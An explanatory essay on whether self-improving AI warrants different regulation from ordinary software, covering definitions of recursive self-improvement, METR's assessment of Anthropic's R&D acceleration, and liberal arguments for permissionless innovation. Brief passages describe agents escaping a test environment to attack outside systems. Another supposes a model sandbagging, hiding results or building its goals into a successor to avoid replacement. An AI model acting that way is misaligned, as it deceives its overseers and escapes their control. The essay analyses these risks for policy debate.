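# Should self-improving AI be regulated differently from ordinary software?

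## The argument, and the terms it uses

Self-improving AI is artificial intelligence that makes itself or its successor more capable. Mathematicians and computer scientists have discussed the idea since at least the 1960s. It became a political subject in 2026, when the largest AI companies reported that their models now write much of the code behind later models, and some of the companies' leaders warned in public that people could lose control of the process. One proposal in the resulting debate is that the law should stop treating such systems as ordinary software.

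Developers can write and sell ordinary software without asking a regulator first. The argument for treating self-improving AI differently is that the law should allow this freedom only while the people behind a product know roughly what it will do, can repair it, and must answer for the damage it causes, and that a product that remakes itself weakens all three conditions. *Artificial intelligence needs rules before humans lose control*, an opinion piece in a Tucson newspaper, presents a popular version of this argument. It contrasts an application that a programmer keeps updating for paying customers with one that "evolves to remake itself", and argues that with AI "Adam Smith may not apply". Critics answer that engineers have always used their tools to build better tools, that people still decide what gets built, and that existing law can address the harm. Much of the disagreement is about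 definitions, because "self-improving" can describe a mail filter as well as a hypothetical series of machines that each design the next.

### Models, training and agents

A modern AI product is built around a model, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, explains how developers make one. Information passes through layers of simple connected units, and the strength of each connection is called its weight. During training, the developer runs examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. Nobody writes the resulting rules by hand, so an engineer who opens a model finds numbers rather than written instructions like those in a payroll program.

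This is true of every such model, including one that never changes after release. So some of the unpredictability that people attribute to self-improvement exists without it, and anyone arguing for special rules has to show what self-improvement adds.

Developers train a model in stages. Pre-training gives the model broad knowledge, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model, for instance by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. The developer then combines the model with filters, web access and a chat window to make a system that people can use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses the model GPT-5. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

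Developers can offer a system to customers or use it themselves, which is called internal deployment. Internal deployment matters here because a company can use a model to help develop its successor without releasing either. Rules that apply only once a system is sold would not cover that work, and outsiders know especially little about it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

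An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a code editor. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, describes the mechanism as a loop in which the system reads the state of the task, takes an action, reads the result, and continues until it meets a stopping condition. A model that answers a single question is not an agent until it runs inside such a loop. The software around the model, including its standing instructions, tool definitions, memory and stopping rules, is called the harness.

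A system can thus change in two places, its harness and its weights. The harness is largely text and code, which an engineer can compare with last week's version and the agent can also edit. The weights are numbers, and an engineer can learn little about what the model will now do by comparing old ones with new ones. Changes also differ in how long they last. Chen and colleagues point out that a corrected answer disappears when the task ends and an adjustment to the weights during use may last a session, while changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely.

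### How ordinary software reaches the market

A company that writes a spreadsheet program or a game can usually put it on sale the same day. Prior approval, a rule that an activity may begin only with a regulator's permission, is the exception for software and mostly applies to programs inside something dangerous, such as an aircraft or a medical device. For other software, the law deals with problems after release. Contract law holds sellers to their promises. Consumer law forbids misleading claims and gives buyers remedies for faulty goods. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, gives the maker a reason to take care beforehand. It often requires proof of carelessness; when it doesn't, it is called strict liability. Banks, hospitals and other regulated businesses must also follow the rules of their own industries.

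This arrangement assumes that the product is fixed at release, so that customers run the same program that testers examined. It also assumes that the maker decides on each later change, and that when something goes wrong, an engineer can trace the fault and send out a repair.

Real software has never matched this picture exactly. Online services change many times a week, and large programs contain errors that nobody foresaw. Still, someone at the company chose each update, or at least allowed it, and an engineer with the right records can usually reproduce an error and find the line that caused it. Rules for AI start from a similar picture. The law firm Katten writes in *When AI Runs Itself*, published in the National Law Review, that most frameworks for governing AI assume that a human can observe a system, evaluate it and intervene. Katten sells advice to companies that must follow such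 frameworks, but readers can easily check its claim against the framework it cites from the US standards institute NIST, which lists the ability to shut down or modify a system among practical safety measures.

### Acting alone and changing alone

"Without human intervention" can mean that nobody approves a system's individual actions, or that nobody approves the changes from one version of the system to the next. Public argument tends to treat these as a single problem. The Tucson piece moves from AI models that escape their test environments to programs that remake themselves without distinguishing the two. The National Law Review article opens with an incident in which more than 1,200 agents broke out of a developer's test environment and attacked outside systems, and then turns to self-improvement, although its account of the incident describes no agent that had altered itself. A rule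 about self-improvement would not prevent the serious damage that a system can do even if its weights and harness never change.

Five cases help to keep the two apart.

A trading program buys and sells shares within milliseconds. No person could approve each order, so the program acts entirely on its own. But the version that runs on Friday is the same one its maker installed on Monday, and engineers can replay the day's data, find the rule that produced a bad order and correct it. All three assumptions behind ordinary software law hold. Financial regulators address the program's speed separately, by requiring firms to name supervisors for the automated systems they deploy. Katten's lawyers recommend the same approach for AI in general.

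Self-improvement, defined as a change that an AI system makes to itself or its successor and that raises its capability, covers much more than the argument needs. For example, a spam filter might retrain every night on the messages that users marked as junk that day, without anyone approving the new version. It meets the definition whenever its accuracy rises, but the change is narrow. The filter still sorts mail, and its maker chose the learning method, can test each version against known messages, and can restore the previous version if the new one is worse. Few people would want to require a licence for such a filter.

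Next, suppose a programming agent has a slow search tool, writes a better one and uses it in every later task. Chen and colleagues cite research systems that rewrite their own code, including the Gödel Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine. An engineer can read the new tool, which is an advantage over a change in the weights. But the maker neither wrote it nor asked for it, and it may let the agent access more than before, such as a database the old tool could not open. Any tests the maker ran before release were on an agent without that tool.

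The fourth case is a laboratory where AI writes most of the code and people approve each training run, so on paper nothing changes without a person. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports something like this level of AI coding. By its own count, Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, in a year when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Human oversight is the ability of people to see what a system does, understand it, and stop or correct it in time. Whether approving a training run amounts to oversight depends on what the person approving it knows. If AI wrote the code, ran the tests and summarised the results, that person's approval may add very little. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside the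 company, including in safety evaluations, and that human operators may struggle to verify that oversight.

The last case is a loop with no person in it. One version of a model designs, trains and tests the next, which then builds its own successor. Anthropic's definition, quoted in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), is an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". The Hindustan Times explainer *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (June 2026) lists work that people at AI companies still do and that such a loop would have to take over, including finding new sources of training data and checking the results of training for harm. Some of their tasks, such as negotiating for a collection of undigitised scientific papers, look hard to automate. In this case acting and changing are the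 same thing, since the system's task is to produce the change. None of the three assumptions holds, because there is no fixed product, nobody at the company decides on the change, and a fault in the tenth version may go back to a choice that the second version made.

### What makes improvement recursive

Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, set out the idea behind that last case in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought that earlier machines would design all later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they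 would devise. People who quote him often leave out a condition he attached. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided that it was "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

Good's steps show that one machine could design a better one, but not that the gains would continue. The missing assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers later named the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. If that holds, repeated redesign turns a small first gain into a very large one, but if each gain makes the next one harder to find, progress levels off.

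Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, used this difference to define three levels. In self-modification, a program changes its own code without getting better, as computer viruses do to escape detection. In self-improvement, a program tunes itself to its task, usually with large early gains and small later ones. In his example, someone takes a program that speeds up other programs and runs it on its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires that the system also get better at improving itself, so that each version is better at designing the next. More memory or faster chips do not count by themselves, because they don't increase that ability. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example of RSI.

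Yampolskiy also distinguished direct RSI, in which the system makes every modification itself, from indirect RSI, in which it works in a team, for example with human scientists. This distinction is relevant to present laboratories. He doubted that a mixed team's work should be called "self-improvement" at all while its human members stay the same.

Eleven years later, with many partial examples available, Chen and colleagues classify systems by who or what checks each change. With a human in the loop, a person reviews every change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test result is used to judge each change, while people audit the outcomes and control what goes into use. In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the research in their survey has a human on the loop.

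The survey's distinction between bounded refinement and open-ended RSI is a better guide to how much there is to worry about than how closed the loop is, since even a spam filter retrained every night can run in a closed loop. Bounded refinement improves a system against a fixed outside standard, while open-ended RSI also changes the standard or the machinery that applies it. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses "recursive" in the bounded sense. Its method repeatedly attacks a model and retrains it to resist the attacks, but the search procedure and the tests stay the same. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, described the open-ended kind in his Harvard Gazette interview. He suggested that people might ask each new AI to refine the definition of "better", and that after a few generations the descendants could be quite different from their ancestors.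 He took this as a sign both of how hard it is to get such a process going and of how far it could stray.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, draws a different distinction, between weak and strong recursion, in Hyperdimensional in November 2026. Recursion is weak when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make iron and railways carried the materials for more railways. It is strong when a technology can autonomously plan and carry out the development of its successor, which as far as he knows has never happened. He tells the two apart by who specifies the tasks. The evaluation group METR had just estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Ball suspects that human researchers very often specified those tasks, under objectives that human managers had set,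 so he classes the result as weak recursion. He wants laws that keep people in actual control of AI development, and he opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI. Such a ban would hurt OpenAI, where Ball works, though he writes in his own name.

His question is a good one for a regulator because records can show who set the goal, who chose the experiment and who accepted the result. The answer is less certain when a researcher picks one of ten plans that the model drafted. Many cases fall between the smith's iron and the autonomous successor, with planning shifting gradually to the machine.

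There is also some doubt about what the "self" is. Yampolskiy noted that most of the original code may be gone after several rounds of RSI, and suggested that the system is building a different one to pursue the same goals. Taking a sceptical view in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that self-improvement is only as good as the automatic signal that replaces human judgment in a particular task, and that where people draw the boundary of the system affects what they believe it can do. The boundary also matters legally. If the successor is a new product, its maker can test it and answer for it afresh, but if it is the old product in an altered state, an approval given years ago might still cover it.

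Applied to the five cases, the schemes give these results:

| Case | Acts alone | Changes alone | Yampolskiy | Chen and colleagues | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading program | Yes | No | No self-improvement | No loop | No recursion |
| Nightly spam filter | Yes | Yes, within one task | Self-improvement | Human on the loop, or closed | No recursion |
| Agent that rewrites its tools | Yes | Yes | Self-improvement; RSI if better tools lead to better rewriting | Human on the loop, or closed | Weak |
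| Laboratory with approved training runs | In part | No | Indirect RSI | Human in the loop for runs, on the loop for code | Weak |
| Loop with no person | Yes | Yes | Direct RSI | Closed | Strong |

The schemes agree on the trading program and the loop with no person in it. They are least clear about the agent and the laboratory, the cases AI companies are working on now.

### The argument in five premises

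The conclusion is that regulators should treat self-improving AI differently from ordinary software. It depends on all of the following premises, and most critics of the argument accept some of them. The argument has almost no force when applied to the spam filter and the most force when applied to full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI builds its successor with no human involvement.

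1. Companies may sell software without prior approval because they can foresee roughly what it will do, correct it when it goes wrong, and pay for the harm it causes. This is a claim about why the freedom exists, and there are rival explanations. If the real reason is that most software does little damage when it fails, then a loss of foresight matters only where the possible damage is large.

2. Self-improvement weakens foresight. Good's remark about principles he could not guess is an early statement of this. Yampolskiy gives a technical reason: a proof that a program is safe covers only the code that someone examined, and each rewrite calls for a new proof, although he expects a slightly altered program to be easier to prove safe again than an entirely new one. Zheng and colleagues make a similar point about trained models, whose safety training does not necessarily carry over to the next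 version. The premise needs more than this, however, since models that people retrain are also hard to predict.

3. Self-improvement weakens human oversight. In the Mail & Guardian's *Should humans control autonomous AI?* (2026), an opinion piece, the reason is pace: RSI could outrun evaluators and regulators in a way that retraining led by people does not. The laboratory case suggests a quieter route, in which people keep the power to approve and lose the understanding that gave their approval its value. A defender of present practice can reply that AI also helps people to watch AI.

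4. Self-improvement weakens liability, because a court may find it hard to connect the harm with anything a person did or neglected to do. Legislators have begun to respond. A California statute, AB 316, stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, as Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* explains, but it leaves them free to dispute causation and foreseeability. That ties this premise to the one about foresight: the less a maker could have predicted, the better its remaining defence.

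5. Separate rules would do better than existing ones. A system can be unpredictable, hard to oversee and awkward for the courts, and a new rule can still make matters worse. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, of February 2026, Ball noted that no rule then required testing or explanation for AI systems that other AI systems had engineered, and he nevertheless opposed imposing one at that time, because he doubted that policymakers could design it well. The possible rules also differ greatly in cost. Under a pre-approved change plan, a regulator accepts in advance a description of how a product may change without new approval. A waiting period would bar a developer, for a set time after training, from using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. A ban on full RSI would leave the spam filter and the trading program alone, and perhaps the laboratory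 too, depending on how its drafters define human involvement.

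## How far AI systems improve themselves today

By late 2026, AI systems did much of the work of building their successors, under human direction. Present practice is close to the laboratory case, in which AI writes most of the code and people approve the training runs. It is still unclear how much this speeds up research, and whether the speedup leads to further speedups. Most of the evidence concerns Anthropic, which has published its own figures and let outside evaluators examine its internal data for eleven weeks.

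### What the companies report

Claude's share of over 80% covers only the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The company's leaders put the share above 90% when scripts and experimental code are included, The Decoder reports. The merged share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer produced eight times as much code per day as in the years before coding agents, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

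The share of code that AI writes is also a poor guide to who is in charge. An engineer who asks for a function, reads it and merges it still decides what goes into the codebase. Anthropic tried to measure decision-making more directly in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development. It reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Humans still supervise the work that Claude leads. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure depends on Claude's judgment of its own role. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly near full automation by the end of that year. Half a year of ratings is limited evidence for that forecast.

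In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The announcement relies on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. OpenAI's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

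Employees give much higher estimates of how much AI helps them. When Anthropic surveyed 130 of its staff in March 2026, the median respondent thought that Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, multiplied their output by four. According to The Decoder, Anthropic thought the real number was a bit lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim would mean the company would be just as happy to lose all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including in meetings. The article describes this as very unlikely. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already objected to using a staff survey as evidence, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated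 answers to such questions.

Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) thinks the code figures are more informative than they look. He put the eightfold increase into several standard economic models, and in every one, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. His result also assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, which Anthropic's caveat puts in doubt.

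### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. It takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

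The evaluators studied records and people. Markus Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that they neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. But they did get those models' test scores, which outsiders don't normally see. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased models finished training between July and October, so anyone who followed only the public launches would have had an out-of-date picture.

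METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI designed to combine results from many benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, into one score. METR found that the scores of successive Anthropic models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The main conclusion draws on this calculation and on non-public evidence. Most of the METR staff on the project judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one, and some of the team disagreed with the conclusion.

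The confidence interval makes the benchmark estimate look more certain than it is. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty is spread across the test tasks. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. METR also ran the analysis with models from all developers and got 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

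A company can speed up because it hired well or found a good idea, not only because it uses AI. METR was confident that it could rule out faster growth in the computing power used for training as an explanation. To judge the other explanations, it had to weigh conflicting testimony. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

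If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. Both figures are rough guesses, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share.

Nearly all of this contribution was assistance to human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". This fits Dean Ball's description of the result as weak recursion. In informal emoji polls on Slack, staff rated themselves about twelve times as productive with the best internal model as without AI, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Even if the twelvefold gain were accurate, the models would not improve twelve times faster,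 because experiments may still have to wait for training runs, and most fail however quickly someone sets them up.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published text. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and disclose the redactions, and it told readers that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap"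 for going faster. Both reasons may be true, but commercial sensitivity alone would have given Anthropic a reason to redact.

Some details of the process also affect how far to trust the result. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. These details don't suggest that METR got the answer wrong, but outsiders cannot reproduce the central estimate, and it covers only one company.

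### What Anthropic has told the public

Anthropic acknowledged in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

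The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these measurements, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, comparing the assessment with the policy, thought the company had already passed its threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

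In September Anthropic still reported no sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document published with the model, put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more. Part of the gap between that figure and METR's comes from newer data. Mowshowitz writes that adding recent internal models raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7, in another Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

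AI now contributes to Anthropic's research. In the prospectus for its share sale, the company tells investors that progress could go "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It also warns that models could pass flaws on to their successors, and that these would be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

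These warnings are not measurements. Companies that sell shares routinely list everything that might go wrong, and shareholders find it harder to sue over a disclosed risk. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to present rapid progress as within reach. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement, or "closing the loop", the core of the business plan. Both the warnings and the optimism in the prospectus should therefore be discounted. The August report, where the private estimate was higher than the public wording suggested, deserves more weight.

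### An experiment with agents that rewrite themselves

Company-wide figures mix the effect of AI with the effects of hiring, new chips and human ideas. Small experiments can separate them. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Zhang, Hu and colleagues started with a simple programming agent and let it edit its own code. In each of 80 rounds, their system picked an agent from an archive and had it propose and write a change to itself based on its past failures. The system then tested the new version on programming problems and added it to the archive if it still worked.

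The researchers kept the underlying model's weights, the test problems, and the procedure for picking which agent to alter fixed. The agents improved only their harness, the code that surrounds the model. For example, they gave themselves finer tools for viewing and editing files, and began drafting several solutions and choosing among them. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults to repair, and from about 14% to 31% on a second benchmark that covers several programming languages.

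To test whether the process was recursive, the researchers repeated the experiment with the original agent making all the changes, so that improved agents never modified anything. Scores still rose, but by less. The improved agents were therefore better than the original at producing further improvements, as Yampolskiy's definition of RSI requires.

The experiment was a favourable case for self-improvement because repairing software and rewriting a software agent require nearly the same skill. An agent that got better at chemistry would not become better at editing itself. The fixed model also limited how much the agent could improve, since better tools can only bring out abilities the model already has. To go further, an agent would have to train a new model, which takes far more money and computing power than editing a few files.

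### When a loop sustains itself

Recursive improvement can level off if each gain is smaller than the last. Suppose that AI tools first raise a laboratory's research output by 10%, and that the extra research leads to better tools. If each gain leads to another that is 80% as large, the second gain is 8 percentage points, the third 6.4 and the fourth about 5.1. The total approaches 50 points (10 divided by 1 − 0.8) as further gains shrink toward zero. If each gain instead leads to a larger one, progress increases with every cycle.

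| What each gain yields in the next cycle | Total after 5 cycles | Total after 10 cycles | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 of itself | 19 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| 0.8 of itself | 34 points | 45 points | 50 points |
| 1.0 of itself | 50 points | 100 points | None |
| 1.2 of itself | 74 points | 260 points | None |

A nuclear chain reaction has the same threshold. It dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, and grows if each causes more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* takes its name from this threshold. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) apply the threshold to the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles once. If AI does all the research and this number is above one, each doubling comes sooner than the last, even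 with no new chips. If it is below one, problems get harder faster than the researchers get better. This puts what Chalmers named the proportionality thesis in a form that data could in principle support or refute. The data are sparse, and Eth and Davidson could not settle whether the number is above one.

METR's estimate of doubled progress does not show the yield per cycle either, because a laboratory that gives its staff an excellent tool might go twice as fast from then on and never speed up again. To measure that yield, an evaluator would have to check whether each better model raises the rate of progress further, after subtracting what new staff and chips contributed. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that this feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

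METR's findings two months later are compatible with that but less comforting. Its staff saw no strong diminishing returns, and no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the following twelve months. They warned that they might be missing important bottlenecks, since their view had changed several times as they got more detailed information. The yield can also change. People's share of the work limits how fast each cycle can go, and that limit loosens as AI takes over more of their tasks. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away, but grants that the estimates could be wrong or that some bottleneck could intervene.

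A yield below one can still matter to a regulator. In the example, the loop turns a 10% gain into a 50% gain before it dies out, and evaluators would have to keep up with that pace whether or not it continued.

### The case for doubt

Sceptics can argue that computing power limits how fast AI can improve itself. AI models have improved for years largely because developers trained them on more and better chips, which the self-improvement loop does not produce and which come from factories that take years to build. METR's staff thought in advance that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on growth in computing power, according to the German translation of their summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. They found that growth in training compute did not speed up enough to explain why progress sped up.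 This does not refute the sceptics, because steady growth in computing power may still account for much of the progress itself, both before October 2025 and since.

Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast and could explain part of the doubling. The index favours tasks with answers that a computer can check, and gains there may not carry over to deciding which experiment is worth doing. METR gives these as reasons its estimate may be too high, but adds that it may be too low because some growth rates had recently risen again and the index has at times understated growth in real-world effects.

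Critics can fairly object that the figures for merged code and the claims about research that Claude "leads" and about OpenAI's intern are self-reported. The objection applies less to METR's work. Anthropic supplied the data, but METR chose its own methods and reached its own conclusions. Self-reported figures also do not always flatter the company, since Anthropic's public estimate in August was lower than METR's.

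In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts that self-improvement may be technically possible but argues that most AIs capable of it would have good reasons not to do it. People fear a much more capable AI because it might pursue goals that conflict with theirs and they could not stop it. Similarly, an AI that builds a more capable successor risks creating a rival that will replace it, unless it knows how to make the successor share its goals. Salib therefore disputes Good's assumption that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines because it could.

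The argument requires an AI that has lasting goals of its own, recognises that its successor may not share them, and is free to refuse. The last condition is the least likely to hold when a company orders the improvement. Anthropic decides whether it should have a better model, and Claude writes the code it is asked to write. Many of the tasks are small, such as making a training program run faster, and an agent can complete one without considering whether the next model should exist. A model without lasting goals also has none to protect by refusing. If a model did refuse, its developer could retrain it or give the job to another model, and a developer racing competitors would have a strong reason to do so.

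Salib could reply that a sufficiently capable AI could evade its orders. A model that feared its successor might work slowly, hide useful results, or try to build its own goals into the next version. But that would not be reassuring, because self-improvement would stall only if the AI deceived the people in charge of it. Salib's reasoning is more convincing for full recursive self-improvement without human orders, where the AI itself would decide whether to build a successor. It gives little reason to expect a slowdown in the laboratories of 2026, where people ask for the improvement.

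## Why software companies may usually act without permission

The argument's first premise is that companies may sell software without permission because they can foresee and control what it does and pay for any harm it causes. That is doubtful as an account of how the freedom arose. Liberal legal systems let people do whatever the law does not forbid, and nobody ever passed a law requiring permission for most software. Companies have also kept the freedom even though their licences exclude much of their liability for faults. The premise is more plausible as a justification for the freedom, though the freedom's defenders offer other justifications.

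### The philosophical case

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may coerce a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people. Mill based his case for free trade on separate grounds, although defenders of free enterprise often cite this harm principle. Anyone who sells goods to the public affects other people, he wrote, so society may in principle regulate the sale. He opposed most restrictions on trade because he thought goods were cheaper and better when producers were free.

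Mill's discussion of poisons shows how much regulation he would accept. He rejected a ban because poisons have lawful uses. He also rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would obstruct honest buyers. He accepted warning labels and requiring sellers to record who bought the poison and why. He also wrote that conduct is no longer a matter of individual liberty once it carries a "definite risk of damage" to others. A regulator who follows Mill may act before an accident, but has to show that the risk is more than conceivable.

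In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued for freedom on the grounds that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people, and much of it concerns particular times and places. For example, a shipper who fills half-empty steamers knows which ship has room this week, but a planning office would find out too late. Prices let people act on such knowledge without anyone having to collect it. Similarly, a company that writes booking software for dentists knows more than an official about what works, because it hears from dentists every day.

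But a price can leave out damage to people who neither buy nor sell the product. Hayek acknowledged this in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), where he cited factory smoke as an example and accepted limits on poisonous substances. His argument also assumes that someone has the relevant knowledge. If an AI system produces a version of itself that its maker does not understand, the maker has little special knowledge for a regulator to override.

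Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst who has worked at free-market research institutes, would say that software companies should usually be free to act without permission because experiments create new knowledge. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that the law should allow new technologies by default, that anyone who wants to stop one should have to show serious harm, and that society can deal with most problems as they appear. Rules written for the worst case can prevent inventions, and this loss is easy to overlook because people don't notice the absence of something that never existed.

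People can learn from mistakes only if they survive them. Thierer accepts that precaution may be right when harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. People who fear self-improving AI think it could meet these conditions. His supporters can reply that losing control of an AI would be irreversible and catastrophic, but that nobody has yet observed this harm, so it is neither tangible nor immediate.

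### Self-policing

In September 2026, President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson used similar reasoning to argue against regulating AI. Shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, Johnson told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building the technology to know its details. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reports him as saying that the companies could stop their work at any time and had a "corporate responsibility" to make safe products. But he told NBC the same day that some guardrails were necessary. In March he had asked for a single national framework while urging government to resist "the siren song of control", according to Fox News' *Johnson says US will win AI race*.

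Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, replied that this reasoning would also stop Congress from overseeing medicine, energy and aircraft, as Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech Bros 'Regulate Themselves'* reports. Lieu chose good examples, because Congress created an agency that hires engineers to inspect aircraft. Johnson could answer that those engineers learned from decades of flights and crashes, and that nobody has comparable experience with AI that builds AI. That inexperience is a reason to expect early rules to be crude, but it does not show that the companies know enough, and Johnson observed that they disagreed about what the guardrails should be.

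Common Dreams reports that on 29 September, after meeting executives who had signed a voluntary safety accord, Trump said they "don't want anything to go wrong" because "their companies are at stake", and that they would be "policing each other". AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that he also said the Justice Department and the FBI already provide regulation. Those agencies mostly investigate offences after they occur, so companies can still act without getting permission from them first.

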